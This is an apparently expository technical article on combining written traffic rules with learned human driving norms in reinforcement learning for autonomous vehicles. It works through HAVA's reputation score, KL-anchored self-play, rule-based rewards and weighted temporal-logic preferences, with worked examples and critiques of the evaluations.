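Closed-loop training addresses compounding error by having the policy drive in a simulator, where it gets into the situations its own mistakes lead to and practises recovering from them. The recordings often contain no human action for those situations, so the designers need another way to judge the policy's actions, usually a reward.

*Imitation Is Not Enough*, a 2022 paper led by Waymo researchers, was an early large-scale attempt to combine imitation with reinforcement learning on real driving data, using a simple safety reward. Imitation alone worked well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly, while the combination helped most in the hardest ones. The paper used far less data than Waymo's later scaling study, so imitation alone might now do better in some of those hard situations. But the reward also treated a collision as worse than an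 unusual acceleration, which the imitation loss doesn't do no matter how much driving data it covers.

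## How does a reputation score combine rules and learned norms?

A collision penalty is one way to make a policy account for severity, which the imitation loss does not measure. HAVA (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment), the method that Varys and colleagues tested at the SUMO junction, instead keeps the written rules and the learned norms in separate components, each of which only has to produce a set of acceptable actions. HAVA always enforces the written rules. It also tracks the car's *reputation*, a running score that reduces the car's rewards for a while after the car takes an action outside either set.

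### Two sets of actions

In each state s, the written rules give a permitted set RB(s) ("rule-based"), and a model fitted to recorded driving gives a learned set DD(s) ("data-driven"). Because HAVA uses only these sets, the rules can be in temporal logic and the learned norms in a neural network, and engineers can replace one without changing the other. Varys and colleagues point out that earlier hybrid methods required both kinds of norm to be in the same form.

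The policy proposes an action, and HAVA measures the distance d from the proposal to the nearest action in each set. The distance is zero if the proposal is in the set. Each distance then becomes an alignment between 0 and 1:

alignment = max( (τ − d)/τ, 0 )

Here τ is the tolerance, the distance at which alignment reaches zero. Varys and colleagues set it to 1 km/h because they believe human drivers would accept departures up to that size. HAVA keeps the lower of the two alignments, δ. If the proposed action is outside the permitted set, the car takes the nearest permitted action instead.

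At the junction with the camera, the limit was 50 km/h and the learned range on a clear road was 40 to 55 km/h. HAVA would treat five proposals there as follows:

| Speed proposed (km/h) | Distance to permitted set | Distance to learned set | δ | Speed driven (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| 39.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 39.7 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 50.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 50 |
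| 53 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A car that proposes 30 km/h can drive at 30 because it is allowed to break a learned norm, but a car that proposes 53 km/h must drive at 50. δ is zero in both cases, so the reputation score does not distinguish between breaking a norm and breaking a written rule. Written rules take priority only because HAVA replaces actions that they forbid. The car also loses reputation for proposing to speed even though it never speeds, which gives it an incentive to stop making such proposals.

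### Losing and regaining reputation

Reputation, w, is a number from 0 to 1. After each action, HAVA updates it:

new w = min( w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ )

A violation immediately lowers w to δ, and good behaviour raises it again in steps whose size is set by the forgiveness rate α. The 0.001 is needed because e^w − 1 is zero when w is zero, so without it a car that had lost all its reputation could never regain any.

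With α = 10, a car that starts from zero and then follows every norm has a reputation of 0.001 after one step, 0.012 after two and 0.134 after three. The fourth step would take it to 1.57, but δ caps it at 1. (The paper prints 0.141 for the third value, although its later calculations fit 0.134.)

Recovery takes 15 steps with α = 0.5 and 45 steps, or 4.5 seconds of driving, with α = 0.1. Most of the recovery comes at the end, because the increase per step grows with w. With α = 0.1, reputation is 0.17 after 30 steps and 0.30 after 35, then climbs to 1 in the last ten. After a small violation, reputation falls less and recovers much faster. If a car departs from the learned range by 0.5 km/h, its reputation drops to 0.5 and returns to 1 after six steps.

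Under this formula, a car has the least incentive to drive well just after it has driven badly, when its reputation is low. If w is 0.2 and the car departs from the learned range by 0.5 km/h, δ is 0.5, which is above w, so the reputation keeps rising as it would have without the departure. If a large violation has left the car's reputation at zero, a second one straight afterwards only delays its recovery by a step.

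### Weighting the reward

HAVA uses the new reputation to adjust the task reward r:

- if r is zero or positive, the car receives w × r
- if r is negative, the car receives (2 − w) × r

With full reputation, the car gets the ordinary task reward. With a reputation of 0.5, a reward of 40 shrinks to 20 and a penalty of −1 grows to −1.5. At zero, the car gets no reward for progress and every penalty doubles. Negative rewards need their own formula because if they were multiplied by the reputation score, a car with no reputation would receive no penalty.

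The policy must be able to observe w, so Varys and colleagues add it to the state. Reinforcement learning assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects future rewards. If two cars are at the same place and speed but one broke a norm a second ago, the same action will earn them different rewards for the next few seconds. Without w in the state, the learner has to give both cars the same estimate of future reward, some average of the two. It then underestimates how much reward a violation loses, because most of the loss comes later and the learner can't trace it back to the violation. With w in the state, the learner can predict low rewards after a violation and so learns to avoid violations.

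However, the policy can then adapt its driving to its reputation. In the junction experiment, each two-metre stretch of road gives a reward only once. A car with a reputation near zero could therefore get more reward by driving at the slow end of the learned range and collecting those rewards after its reputation recovers. Varys and colleagues do not report whether their cars did this.

### Three routes past a lawn

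Varys and colleagues use a grid world with 49 squares, nine of them lawn, to show how the forgiveness rate α changes which policy is best. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every other step. The written rule is to stay on the grid, and the social norm is to keep off the lawn. They compare three routes: a short red one that starts by crossing the lawn, a yellow one that also crosses it, and a green one that goes around it. Any step on the lawn sets the agent's reputation to zero.

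The red route has six steps, the first two on the lawn. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and α = 10, its return is:

−2 − 2γ − 2γ² − 1.99γ³ − 1.87γ⁴ + 100γ⁵ ≈ 85.4

If nobody minded the car driving on the lawn, the return would be 90.2, so trespassing lowers it by less than 5 points. The car has four clean steps between the lawn and the goal, exactly as many as its reputation needs to recover. With α = 5, recovery takes five steps, so the car's reputation is only 0.26 at the goal and the return falls to about 15.

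| α | Steps to recover | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 85 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −6 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

(The red column follows from the formulas. The paper prints 86 and −5 where the table has 85 and −6.)

As α falls, the best route changes from red to yellow and then, at 1.2, to green. The green route never loses reputation, so its return is the same for every α. Designers can therefore lower α until the green route is best and stop there, because lowering it further won't make another route better than green.

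This search works only if some route avoids the grass. If every route crossed some grass, a lower α would reduce all the returns without making any route acceptable. The penalty for a violation also depends on when it happens. If the car crossed the same two lawn squares just before the goal, it would arrive with almost no reputation and earn almost nothing, even with α = 10.

Varys and colleagues recommend setting α low enough that recovery takes as long as the whole route when the reward comes only at the end. When rewards come throughout, as at the junction, they think recovery only needs to cover a significant part of the drive. The keep-off-the-grass norm was written by hand, so the grid world doesn't test whether HAVA works with norms learned from data.

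### The junction experiment

At the SUMO junction, the car earns 10 points plus the average of its last three chosen speeds for every two metres it travels, so it has an incentive to break any norm that slows it down. It learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each of its 11 possible actions. Varys and colleagues trained it for about 35,000 episodes, each an attempted crossing.

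They also trained two agents for comparison. The rule-only agent had no learned set, and the data-only agent had no permitted set. These are the approximate times at which each driver finished:

| Driver | Finish (steps) | Finish (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 217–225 | 21.7–22.5 |
| HAVA, α = 0.1 | 225 | 22.5 |
| HAVA, α = 0.5 or 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Data-only agent | 160 | 16 |
| Rule-only agent | 150 | 15 |

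The rule-only agent accelerated very hard after about 2.5 seconds, which got it through the junction without stopping to wait. The data-only agent pulled away much as the simulated humans did and, like them, slightly exceeded the speed limit. It slowed as it neared the junction but drove through without giving way. With α = 0.1, HAVA waited about as long as the simulated humans.

HAVA's median departure from the learned norms was 0 km/h and its mean was 0.8 km/h. If at least half of the departures were zero, the rest must have averaged at least 1.6 km/h, which is above the tolerance. A plot of reputation over time also shows that, near step 75, even the car with α = 0.1 departed by more than 1 km/h and lost its whole reputation. HAVA's average finish was at the slow end of the human range, although the reward for speed should push it towards the fast end. Varys and colleagues do not explain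 this.

### Did it drive like a human?

Varys and colleagues judge human likeness with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two lists of numbers. For every value x, it takes the share of each list that is at or below x. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of | F₁(x) − F₂(x) |

Of the 60 drivers who passed the camera with the way clear, 20 percent were doing 40 km/h or less, and 70 percent were doing 45 or less. For a machine that always drives at 45, the shares are 0 and 100 percent. The gaps are 20 and 30 percentage points, and D is 0.3.

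The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same source. Varys and colleagues count a policy as indistinguishable from the human data when p is above 0.05. With 60 speeds in each list, a D of 0.3 gives a p-value of roughly 0.01, so the policy fails. With 20 speeds in each list, the same D gives a p-value of about 0.33, and the policy passes. A high p-value can therefore mean that two drivers are alike or that there is too little data to tell them apart.

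The p-value was 0.42 for HAVA and the simulated humans, 3.3 × 10⁻²³⁹ for the rule-only agent, and 1.2 × 10⁻³²¹ for the data-only agent. Varys and colleagues used ten policies from the last 500 training episodes, and these policies are probably similar to one another. They don't report D or the number of values in each list, but p-values this small are possible only with far more than ten values, so the test presumably compared the individual speeds within each drive. If there were 2,200 speeds on each side (ten drives of 220 steps), a p-value of 0.42 would correspond to a D of about 0.027, which would mean the two sets of speeds were very close overall.

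HAVA's speeds and the simulated humans' speeds can't have come from the same distribution, because the humans occasionally exceeded 50 km/h and HAVA never could. The test didn't detect this difference, so HAVA's policy is "statistically indistinguishable" from human driving only on this test and with this amount of data.

The test also ignores the order of the speeds. A drive played backwards contains the same speeds as the original and would pass perfectly, even though a car that drove that way might stop in the wrong place. A measure that compares drivers' speeds in the same situation would detect the difference.

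### Speeds that depend on one another

The standard p-value assumes that all the values are independent, but a car doing 40 km/h will be doing about 40 a tenth of a second later. *Autocorrelation*, written ρ, measures how closely each value follows the one before it. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), a study of language models that uses the same test, estimates the share of effectively independent values as:

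(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

In that study, the median ρ was only 0.061, so the effective sample size was about 89 percent of the actual one. For speeds a tenth of a second apart, ρ might be about 0.99. The effective sample size would then be 0.5 percent of the actual one, so 2,200 speeds would give about as much information as 11 independent ones.

Ignoring dependence between observations makes p-values too small. *Instability and Information* (2015) compared pairs of correlated series from the same model with identical settings, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still gave low p-values. Adding samples lowered them further. *Goodness-of-Fit tests with Dependent Observations* (2011) found a similar problem with a related test, whose p-values clustered near zero in simulated data.

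This error makes a policy look less human than it is, so it works against HAVA, which passed anyway. It also makes the tiny p-values for the other two agents smaller than they should be. Even so, those agents finished the crossing about six or seven seconds early, which is enough to show that they drove differently.

A sounder test would treat a whole drive as one observation. Another option is a block bootstrap, which resamples whole stretches of driving instead of single speeds to estimate how much D varies by chance. Even then, the test needs a lot of data. In the simulations of *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025), the reliability of the corrected p-values still depended on the sample size and the strength of the dependence. With only ten drives, almost any reasonably similar policy would pass.

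### The simulated humans

A more basic problem is that Varys and colleagues used SUMO's Krauss model both to supply the safety rules and to generate the "human" trajectories.

Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, explain how the model works. At each step, it uses the braking formula for the following distance, solved for the driver's speed instead of the gap:

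safe speed = −bt + √( (bt)² + u² + 2bg )

Here b is the braking rate, t the reaction time, u the speed of the vehicle ahead and g the gap to it. If that vehicle is standing still 16 metres ahead, and the driver reacts in one second and brakes at 4 m/s², the safe speed is 8 metres per second, or about 29 km/h. The simulated driver takes the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, their own top speed, and the speed they can reach with their maximum acceleration. The model can also subtract a random amount to represent imperfect driving.

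The simulated humans drive as fast as the safety rule and their personal limits allow. They follow the safety rule by design, but some have top speeds above the speed limit and can break it. HAVA only had to learn how quickly these drivers accelerate and how fast they prefer to drive. Recordings of real people would include drivers who misjudge a gap or stop to let someone in despite having priority, and the experiment doesn't show how HAVA would handle them.

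The Krauss model may also be unreliable for acceleration, the norm that HAVA was meant to learn. Schrader, Al Abdraboh and Bittle (2023), in *Comparing Measured Driver Behavior Distributions to Results from Car-Following Models*, compared the model with radar measurements of traffic at a signalized junction in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. With SUMO's default settings, the simulated cars accelerated at an average of 0.8 m/s², close to the measured 0.9, but braked harder than real drivers (1.9 against 1.4 m/s²). The simulated distributions also differed in shape from the measured ones, partly because every simulated driver had the same settings.

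Varying the settings, as Varys and colleagues did, doesn't necessarily solve this. When Schrader and colleagues gave each simulated driver values drawn from the radar data, the average acceleration fell to 0.4 m/s² and long queues formed. The model's acceleration setting is a maximum, while the radar had measured drivers' normal acceleration. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shapes of distributions, so a policy could match the simulated drivers perfectly on it and still differ from real drivers.

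### What the other two agents were missing

Unlike HAVA, the data-only agent had no written rules in its reputation score, and Varys and colleagues also switched off SUMO's safety enforcement and crash detection for it. HAVA and the rule-only agent both drove with enforcement on, so it is unclear which difference made the data-only agent drive through the junction without giving way.

The data did contain the right behaviour, because the simulated humans stopped for the crossing vehicle. The agent slowed down but then apparently departed from its learned norm. This makes sense given its rewards: a violation lowered its reputation for up to 45 steps, waiting would have delayed it by several seconds, and hitting the other vehicle would have brought no extra penalty. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a soft penalty may not be enough to make a car give way. It is weaker evidence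 about learning from data itself, because a behavior-cloned policy has no reward for speed and might have stopped as the simulated drivers did.

The two changes would be easy to separate in an experiment. According to SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* documentation, users can switch off the checks on safe speed, acceleration, braking and right of way individually. Running a data-only agent with all the checks on would show how much of HAVA's advantage comes from enforcement, and running HAVA with them off would show whether a reputation score that includes the written rules can make a car give way when SUMO doesn't force it to. The table of proposals suggests it might not, because the score doesn't treat a broken rule as worse than a broken custom.

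The documentation also lists right of way as a check separate from the safe speed, and Erdmann and Wagner describe SUMO's junction behaviour as an addition to the original Krauss model. The duty to give way in the experiment therefore probably came from SUMO's junction rules, although Varys and colleagues attribute the safety rules in general to the Krauss model.

The rule-only agent is a fairer comparison but a weak baseline, because a simple penalty on acceleration in its reward might have removed much of the difference. Varys and colleagues also don't report the size of the accelerations, so it is hard to know how abrupt the driving was. If SUMO's default maximum of 2.6 m/s² applied, the car would have needed more than five seconds to reach 50 km/h from a standstill, brisk but not alarming. They didn't compare HAVA with any other hybrid method.

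### When no action is permitted

Varys and colleagues state that HAVA never violates the written rules. This holds as long as a permitted action exists, because HAVA replaces every forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. But their definition of RB allows it to return an empty set, which leaves no nearest permitted action to carry out and no distance from which to calculate alignment. They don't describe what the car should do in that case.

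Such states can occur in traffic. Another driver may cut in so closely that even full braking leaves too small a gap, or the car may come over a hill and find a queue inside its stopping distance. The Krauss model has the same limitation. Erdmann and Wagner note that its proof of crash avoidance only covers vehicles that start at a safe speed. Vehicles that start at an unsafe speed may crash, so SUMO needs extra care when vehicles change lanes or enter the simulation.

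A real car would need a fallback, such as the action that breaks the rules least. To choose that action, designers would have to rank the written rules against each other, but HAVA puts them all on the upper of its two levels.

HAVA covers the case where both sets contain actions but share none. If everyone on a road drives at 54 to 58 km/h and the limit is 50, the car has to stay at 50 or below. This is at least 4 km/h from the learned range, so its reputation drops to zero and stays there until the drivers around it slow down. The car gets no reward for progress on that road and double the penalty for delays, even though it is doing what its designers want. After the conflict ends, its reputation takes another 45 steps to recover. If a car like this could choose its route, it would learn to avoid roads where people speed.

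### Legal but antisocial driving

Varys and colleagues acknowledge that HAVA can't distinguish social from antisocial driving when both are legal and in the data, and the task reward makes this limitation worse. At the camera, the permitted part of the learned range runs from 40 to 50 km/h. None of these speeds lowers the car's reputation, and the reward is highest at 50, so HAVA should drive at 50 every time, even though 70 percent of the drivers were slower. If one impatient driver accelerates much harder than the rest but stays within the law, the upper end of the range rises and the reward favors copying that driver.

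A rule-only agent will go as far as the law allows, whereas HAVA is also limited to behaviour seen in the data, which is an improvement if the data contain few extreme drivers. Varys and colleagues suggest accounting for how common each behaviour is. This would reduce the influence of a single impatient driver, but not of a bad habit that most people share.

### Tuning and later work

HAVA is meant to save designers from engineering a reward by hand, but designers still have to choose the tolerance and the forgiveness rate, α. Varys and colleagues chose α by trial. They rejected 10 and 0.5 because the car finished too early, and kept 0.1 because it matched the simulated humans. They then used the match with the same kind of drivers as evidence that the method works. This is a mild form of fitting to the test, since they tried only three values. A more convincing experiment would choose α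 at one junction and test it at another with a different layout and traffic. They suggest automatic tuning as future work.

Other researchers have worked on calculating incentives instead of tuning them. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026) uses an ordering of values to train an agent, and illustrates this with an autonomous vehicle that balances safety, comfort and its own goal. The vehicle's behaviour changes with the ordering, so designers still have to choose the ordering, but they state it explicitly and don't have to infer it from a forgiveness rate.

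No one appears to have published a direct follow-up that tests HAVA on real human trajectories. The closest later experiment is the pedestrian-crossing game of Yang and colleagues, which used data from people. Their reinforcement learner with the norms in its reward performed about as well as a language model with the same norms in its prompt. But their method has no separate permitted set, so it doesn't test HAVA's central idea of enforcing some norms and merely encouraging others.

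## How else can training combine rules and human data?

HAVA keeps written rules and learned norms separate and overrides the policy whenever it picks a forbidden action. Other researchers combine the two in the training objective, so the trained policy drives without an override. Some train the policy to stay close to a model of human driving, and others add rule checks to an imitation reward. A third approach keeps the rules fixed and learns only how people weigh their parts.

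### Staying close to a human model

To pull a policy towards human driving, training needs a number for how far apart the two are. A common choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, over the same actions:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise, but its value depends on which set comes first. Suppose a model of human drivers, called the anchor, waits at a narrow gap 90 percent of the time and goes the other 10 percent.

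| Policy | Waits | Goes | D, anchor first | D, policy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the anchor | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Goes half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Hardly ever goes | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |

When the anchor comes first in the divergence, going half the time is penalized as heavily as hardly ever going. A policy that never went would have an infinite divergence, because people sometimes go. When the policy comes first, excessive waiting adds little to the divergence, while excessive going adds a lot.

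In a method they call spiced self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues first train a small network to imitate human driving, then freeze it as an anchor. A second network then learns by self-play, earning 1 point for reaching its destination and losing 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Its training loss also includes its divergence from the anchor, multiplied by 0.075.

The anchor needs only 30 minutes of human driving data, drawn from 200 nine-second scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each scene supplies one trajectory, from a Waymo car driven by an expert. The self-play then runs for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

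Training measures the divergence in situations the policy gets into, which may be ones no recorded driver was in. In those situations, the anchor's probabilities are only guesses. On its own, the 30-minute anchor completed 37 percent of the test scenes without a collision or leaving the road. The policy trained with it completed 96.8 percent, so the reward must have corrected many of the anchor's mistakes.

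In the main test, the policy drove one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while everyone else followed their recorded paths:

| Human data in the anchor | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
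| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it. With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds. For comparison, SMART, an imitation model trained on the full dataset of about 52 days, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 percent.

The results in the other columns are weaker. With 30 minutes of data, total collisions fell by only about a quarter, because collisions that were not the car's fault rose from 0.6 to 1.3 percent of runs. Replayed cars can't react, so one may hit the car if the policy waits where the recorded driver kept going. The policy also left the road more than twice as often, and the share of clean runs hardly changed.

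Some of those off-road excursions may come from the simulator. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' recorded movements, the simulator counted 0.8 percent of them as leaving the road. The figure was 1.2 percent after they rounded the movements to the actions available to the policy. A policy that drove exactly like the recorded drivers would therefore do about as badly on this measure as the spiced policies.

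### Severity, pace and harder scenes

The remaining collisions were milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision changed the car's speed, which is a good predictor of injury. The average change fell only from 2.1 to 1.8 m/s, but the largest halved, from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. The share of collisions with a change above 15 mph (6.7 m/s), where serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent. Only 62 at-fault collisions remained, so 2 percent is probably a single crash.

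The anchor also slowed the policy down, raising its average time to reach the destination from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds. Its average error along the direction of travel, compared with the recorded driver, fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. The destination is wherever the recorded driver was at the end of the scene, usually after nine seconds, so the anchored policy probably still arrived sooner than most people would. Discounting still favours early arrival, and the anchor only partly offsets it.

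On a score for how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the anchor raised the result from 0.680 to 0.725, and more than 30 minutes of data brought no further gain. SMART got 0.755 despite its higher collision rate, so resembling human traffic and driving safely are clearly different achievements. (SMART's score is above the 0.72 that recorded human driving got in the GIGAFLOW tests, so the two scales are probably not the same.)

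Most of the 10,000 scenes involve little interaction. In the 200 scenes where the car's path crossed other paths most often, the best spiced policies had at-fault rates of 2.1 to 2.8 percent, compared with 4.9 percent without an anchor. SMART's rate was 2.7 percent, so its disadvantage on at-fault collisions had nearly disappeared, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that their policies keep the same margins over the alternatives in these scenes. The benefit of the anchor was also smaller when the other cars followed a simple formula that let them brake. The rates were then 3.8 percent without an anchor, 2.8 percent with 30 minutes of data and 3.6 percent with three hours.

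The 30-minute figure also doesn't count the road maps, starting positions and destinations that self-play takes from 50,000 recorded scenes, which total 125 hours. With only ten scenes, the at-fault rate was 14 percent even with the anchor. A team with only half an hour of recordings could not repeat the result. However, maps, starting positions and destinations are much cheaper to collect than good examples of driving. The comparison with the policy without an anchor is fair because that policy used the same information.

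Spiced self-play encodes no traffic laws. The reward covers arrival, collisions and leaving the road, and the published list of the policy's observations includes neither traffic lights nor speed limits. In the videos, spiced policies yield at junctions and keep more distance than the other policies. They do this because the drivers in the anchor's data did, so the anchor would also favour any bad habits those drivers had.

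### A larger anchor

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger anchor, an imitation model trained on Waymo's recordings. The anchor takes the whole scene as input, whereas each simulated driver gets only its surroundings. The method was designed mainly to produce realistic traffic for testing other driving policies. It uses the policy as the first argument of the divergence and can also add a reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the action's probability under the anchor.

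That reward is flawed because it favours always taking the most common action. In the narrow gap, a driver who always waits earns ln 0.9, or −0.11, each time. A driver who copies the anchor exactly earns −0.33 on average, because that driver sometimes goes, and the rarer action earns less. The policy-first divergence contains the same term but adds a bonus for variety that is just large enough to make copying the anchor the best choice.

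SPACeR's experiments are consistent with this. With only the task reward, its realism score was 0.70. Adding the probability reward to a reward for reaching the destination gave 0.69, and adding the divergence instead gave 0.73. The score rose to 0.74 when Chang and colleagues dropped the reward for arriving and kept only the divergence and the penalties for collisions and leaving the road. A policy trained to stay close to human driving apparently makes progress without a reward for arriving, and dropping that reward also removes an incentive to rush.

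As in spiced self-play, the anchor could be fairly poor. One that scored only 0.64 still produced policies that scored 0.73. But the two studies differ on whether a simple cloned anchor is enough. Chang and colleagues tested an earlier method of that kind and found that it raised realism only from 0.710 to 0.716, a much smaller gain than with spiced self-play. They trained for 1 billion steps rather than 20 billion, which may explain the difference. Cornelisse and colleagues also point out that pedestrians and cyclists in SPACeR's main training runs followed their recorded paths, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of practising among real human movements.

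Chang and colleagues warn that the realism score can penalise good driving. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, while SPACeR's car continued straight ahead without touching the kerb and received a low score for map compliance. Like spiced self-play, SPACeR has no term for traffic law beyond staying on the road and not hitting anything.

### Adding the Highway Code to an imitation reward

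Designers who want the law in the training objective can score it directly. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, did this with parts of the UK Highway Code. Their policy, developed at the University of Surrey with colleagues in the US, is a network that takes a camera image and some text and returns a throttle setting, a steering angle and a written explanation. It first learned to imitate a demonstrator in the CARLA simulator. It then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that combined imitation with three rule checks:

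- *Speed.* The car must stay below the lowest of four limits, which depend on the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility.
- *Following distance.* The gap must be at least a basic stopping distance times the largest of four factors, such as one for road conditions.
- *Yielding.* The car must start to slow down when someone has priority, such as a pedestrian at a zebra crossing.

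For each image, training samples four possible actions and uses a simple model of the car's motion to predict where each would lead. A separate vision model has already described the scene in terms such as "wet road" or "pedestrian crossing", which determine which rules apply. An action then gets +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each one it breaks. The reward is:

average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules satisfied − squared distance from the demonstrator's action

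The squared distance adds the squares of the differences in throttle and steering.

The overall pass rate rose from 92.9 percent after imitation to 97.6 percent with the best of three training variants. On a scale from −1 to 1, the speed score rose from 0.92 to 1 and the following-distance score from 0.75 to 0.80. The yielding score rose from −1 to 1, which means that before the rule feedback, the policy had failed to slow down in every case where it should have yielded.

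The policy passed 92.9 percent of all checks despite failing every yielding check, so yielding checks made up at most about 7 percent of the total. Failures in rare situations barely lower the overall pass rate, just as they barely raise the imitation loss.

Dagda and colleagues conclude that imitation alone doesn't reliably teach yielding. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because the demonstrator was an automated rule-based agent, not a person. They describe it as reacting to red lights and obstacles ahead, but don't mention whether it slowed for people waiting to cross. The policy also imitated it poorly, with an average throttle error of 47 percent that fell to 19 percent only during the reinforcement learning. The policy may therefore have failed to yield because its demonstrator did, or because it hadn't yet learned to copy the demonstrator. The method would work the same way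 with recordings of human drivers, but they didn't test it on any.

The test was also open-loop, on about 3,600 recorded images. A perfect yielding score means that the car would have begun to slow down in each image, not that it would have stopped in time. The best variant braked more and accelerated less than the other two, and the reward has no term for progress, so a closed-loop test might show that it drives too cautiously.

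Both training and testing used the same rule checks and the same kind of scene description, so an error in either could go unnoticed. This may have happened with the speed rule on icy roads. Its pass rate rose from 44 to 100 percent, although Dagda and colleagues describe collecting their data only in clear and rainy weather. The vision model may have mistaken wet roads for icy ones.

### What each rule contributed

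To find out what each rule taught the policy, Dagda and colleagues retrained the best variant three times, leaving out a different rule each time. The violation rates were:

| Rules in the reward | Yielding | Speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without yielding | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

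They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. This fits the following-distance column, where results are worst without that rule, but not the yielding column. Leaving out the speed rule increased yielding violations almost as much as leaving out the yielding rule, and leaving out the following-distance rule increased them only a little less.

This is odd, because the reward averages the rule scores, so with one rule fewer the yielding rule should count for more and the policy should break it less. The rules may overlap, since all three reward slowing down and the speed rule lowers the speed limit when other road users are near. The table suggests that adding or removing one rule can change how well the others work.

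### How a sum can favour a violation

The reward also allows the policy to break a rule in exchange for driving more like the demonstrator. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing, and the demonstrator drove on with the throttle at 0.9. The speed, distance and yielding rules all apply. The car is following the first two, but it can follow the yielding rule only by releasing the throttle. The steering is the same either way.

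| Action | Rules satisfied | Rule score with bonus | Imitation penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on at 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Release the throttle | 3 of 3 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The reward is higher for driving on because the two rules the car already obeys reduce the penalty for breaking the yielding rule. If only the yielding rule applied, driving on would score −1 and the car would slow down. With n rules in force, breaking one lowers the reward by 2.05/n, so the problem gets worse as engineers encode more of the Highway Code. With ten rules, a throttle difference of 0.46 would be enough to outweigh a violation.

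For such cases, Knox and colleagues propose checking that the reward ranks two trajectories the same way people do when people agree on which is better. This reward fails the check, assuming people would prefer that the car stop for the pedestrian.

Weighting the rules more heavily would help. Throttle runs from 0 to 1 and steering from −1 to 1, so the imitation penalty cannot exceed 5. With three rules in force, multiplying the rule score by eight would make every violation outweigh any possible gain in imitation. The rules would still be weighted equally against one another, so driving slightly too close would be penalized exactly as much as failing to yield. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would at least force designers to state how much of one thing they would give up for another.

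### Fixed rules, learned weights

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid this kind of trade by not adding anything up. They start from a traffic rule in signal temporal logic and keep it fixed. Each part of the rule gets a positive weight, which multiplies its robustness before the usual minimum or maximum. For two requirements joined by "and", the score is:

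weighted robustness = min( w₁r₁, w₂r₂ )

Suppose a car approaching a crossing must stay below a speed limit and stop before a line. Its two margins are how far it stays below the limit and how much room it leaves before the line:

| Trajectory | Speed margin (m/s) | Room before the line (m) | Score, both weights 1 | Score, weights 3 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk, stops early | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
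| Slower, stops late | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very slow, stops over the line | 8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Changing the weights reverses the order of the two lawful trajectories, so the weights can express different preferences. But a positive weight never changes the sign of a margin. Whatever the weights, a trajectory that crosses the line has a negative score, and one that satisfies both requirements with room to spare has a positive score. If the designers added the unweighted margins instead, the car that stopped over the line would score highest, with 7.5 against 5 for each of the others.

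Karagulle and colleagues learned the weights from people's choices. They simulated 100 lawful trajectories for a stop sign and 100 for a pedestrian crossing, then grouped them into 50 pairs per scenario. Eight participants in each scenario picked the trajectory they preferred in every pair. The researchers then tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the set that agreed with the most choices.

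The stop sign rule requires a car's speed to equal zero, which means at least zero and at most zero. The robustness of this requirement can never be above zero, so every car that stops properly scores zero, and no choice of weights can rank those cars. The researchers replaced the requirement with a switch worth plus infinity when the car is standing still and minus infinity when it isn't, so the other parts of the rule decide the ranking among cars that stop.

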